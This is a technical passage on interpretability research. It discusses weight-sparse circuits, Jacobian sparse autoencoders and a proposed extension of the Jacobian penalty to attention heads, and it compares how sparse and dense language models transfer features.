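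It is less certain that the pruned circuits are the ones the model uses. Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value and found that the circuit still did the task. When they instead deleted the circuit, performance dropped badly. But in early tests, it was much harder for circuits to keep working when the rest of the network took values from random text, a stricter test because those values vary. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but also reports evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computation.

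Sparse weights don't guarantee that each channel has one meaning. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* recommends weight sparsity as a sure way to get sparse interactions with no interference weights, which holds if channels are the right features. But in the more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

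### Fewer connections between features

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the model unchanged and train two dictionaries together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. Each dictionary keeps its k largest features at every token, with k = 32 in most experiments. The objective is

error of input dictionary + error of output dictionary + (λ/k²) Σ_ij |J_ij|

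where J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Only active features count, so it has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 non-zero entries per token, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary dictionary.

In three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, a moderate λ greatly reduced the number of large derivatives and barely harmed reconstruction. The features were about as interpretable as ordinary ones. Shrinking every derivative equally would also lower the penalty, so Farnik and colleagues checked measures that depend mainly on the largest derivatives. Those measures stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the connections became more concentrated and not just weaker.

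A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but here it usually predicts the effect of larger changes too. When the researchers subtracted 1 from an input feature, the output changed by almost exactly the predicted amount for 97.7 per cent of pairs.

They also repeated the training on models with random weights. The Jacobians of the trained models were sparser than those of the random models, and the penalty increased their sparsity more. So some of the sparsity depends on what the model has learned, and not only on the dictionaries.

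### The same penalty on a head

Farnik and colleagues say that their method works only on MLPs, and no published version for attention heads seems to exist. The mathematics is simpler in one respect. If we hold attention and layer normalisation fixed, the derivative of destination feature i's input at t with respect to source feature j at s is

A_ts T_ij

where T is the head's transfer matrix. An MLP's derivatives change with the text because its neurons switch on and off, but T is the same on every text. Averaged over text, the penalty becomes

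(λ/k²) Σ_ij U_ij |T_ij|

Here U_ij is the average attention that flows from positions where i is active to positions where j is active, counting all other cases as zero. The penalty therefore weights each entry of the transfer matrix by how much it is used, so a large entry adds nothing to the penalty when its U_ij is zero.

For a head that copies a plane, such a penalty would align the two dictionaries. If both use the same pair of perpendicular directions, T is the identity, and its absolute entries sum to 2. If one pair is rotated by 45 degrees, all four entries have absolute value 0.71, and the sum is 2.83. But rotating both pairs together leaves the sum at 2, so the penalty is the same whether the dictionaries use "plural" and "French" or two mixtures of them. Choosing between these pairs would still depend on which directions make the activations sparse.

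Attention adds difficulties because a head can read from many positions, whereas an MLP reads from only one. At the 512th token, a head has access to 512 × 32 = 16,384 active source features. The attention weights sum to one, so the penalty doesn't grow with the length of the text, but an output could still draw small amounts from thousands of sources.

A layer also has several heads. Penalising their summed transfer would allow two heads to have large opposite weights that cancel. Penalising each head separately would prevent this, but it would also penalise a shared behaviour several times.

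Attention patterns change with the features as well. For a source before the destination, the full derivative is

A_ts [T_ij + a_j (v_s − z_t)]

where a_j is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the attention score, and v_s and z_t are, as in the gradient-based ranking of rules, feature i's input with all attention on s and its actual input. For "twitter" in the earlier web-address example, the second term is about 18 times as large as the first, so a penalty that holds attention fixed would miss almost all of its effect.

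The full derivative would include it but would lose the near-linearity that makes the method reliable for MLPs. The derivative would also share the weakness of the gradient-based ranking, since it is close to zero for a position that already has nearly all the attention, even if removing the feature responsible would redirect the head completely.

No choice of dictionaries can raise the rank of T above the head's width. Training could reduce the penalty by moving most source features into directions that the head ignores. But in GPT-2 small, the twelve heads in a layer can together read the full width of the stream, so another head will usually read a feature that one head ignores. On the destination side, a dictionary trained on the whole residual stream could avoid the penalty by detecting features from what was in the stream before the head wrote to it. Training the dictionary on the attention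 output instead would prevent this.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) has a related aim. It trains the features at each layer to predict the sparse features of the next layer, working backwards from the output. This should favour features that matter in later layers, but a feature can be predicted well from many inputs, so the training doesn't require each one to depend on only a few.

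### Do ordinary models work the same way?

A sparse model that closes quotation marks with one value channel shows that one channel is enough for the task. An ordinary model may still use dozens of overlapping transfers, since nothing in its training discourages them.

Draye and colleagues don't claim to preserve the original circuits, and their training evidently reorganised much of what the model does. On two tasks, 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same before and after training. How much this overlap means depends on how many heads they compared, which they don't give alongside the figure. Two random lists of ten heads from GPT-2 small would overlap by about 7 per cent, but two lists of sixty would overlap by 42 per cent. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads.

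At least one failure predicted from a weight-sparse model also occurs in ordinary models. The sparse model's bracket circuit averages over the context, so Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the depth signal and make the model omit the second closing bracket. This happened in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability. The shared failure suggests that the dense models average too, but it doesn't show that they move the average through a single channel.

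The same group also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention layer and MLP. Changing the quotation-type channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. So the dense model has a direction that represents the type of quotation mark, but the edit doesn't show how its heads move that information.

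The bridges could help test this. If E translates dense activations into sparse ones and D translates them back, then D W_OV E, using the sparse model's W_OV, predicts what the dense model's attention moves. Heads in the two models need not match one to one, so the comparison would have to use the whole layer's output, with each model's own attention patterns. A close match would be evidence that the dense model performs the same few transfers in a less convenient basis.

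Jacobian dictionaries avoid the problem of comparing two models because they describe the ordinary model itself. For MLPs, dictionaries may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Attention has no obvious equivalent to the neuron basis, because an MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that a head's value channels lack.
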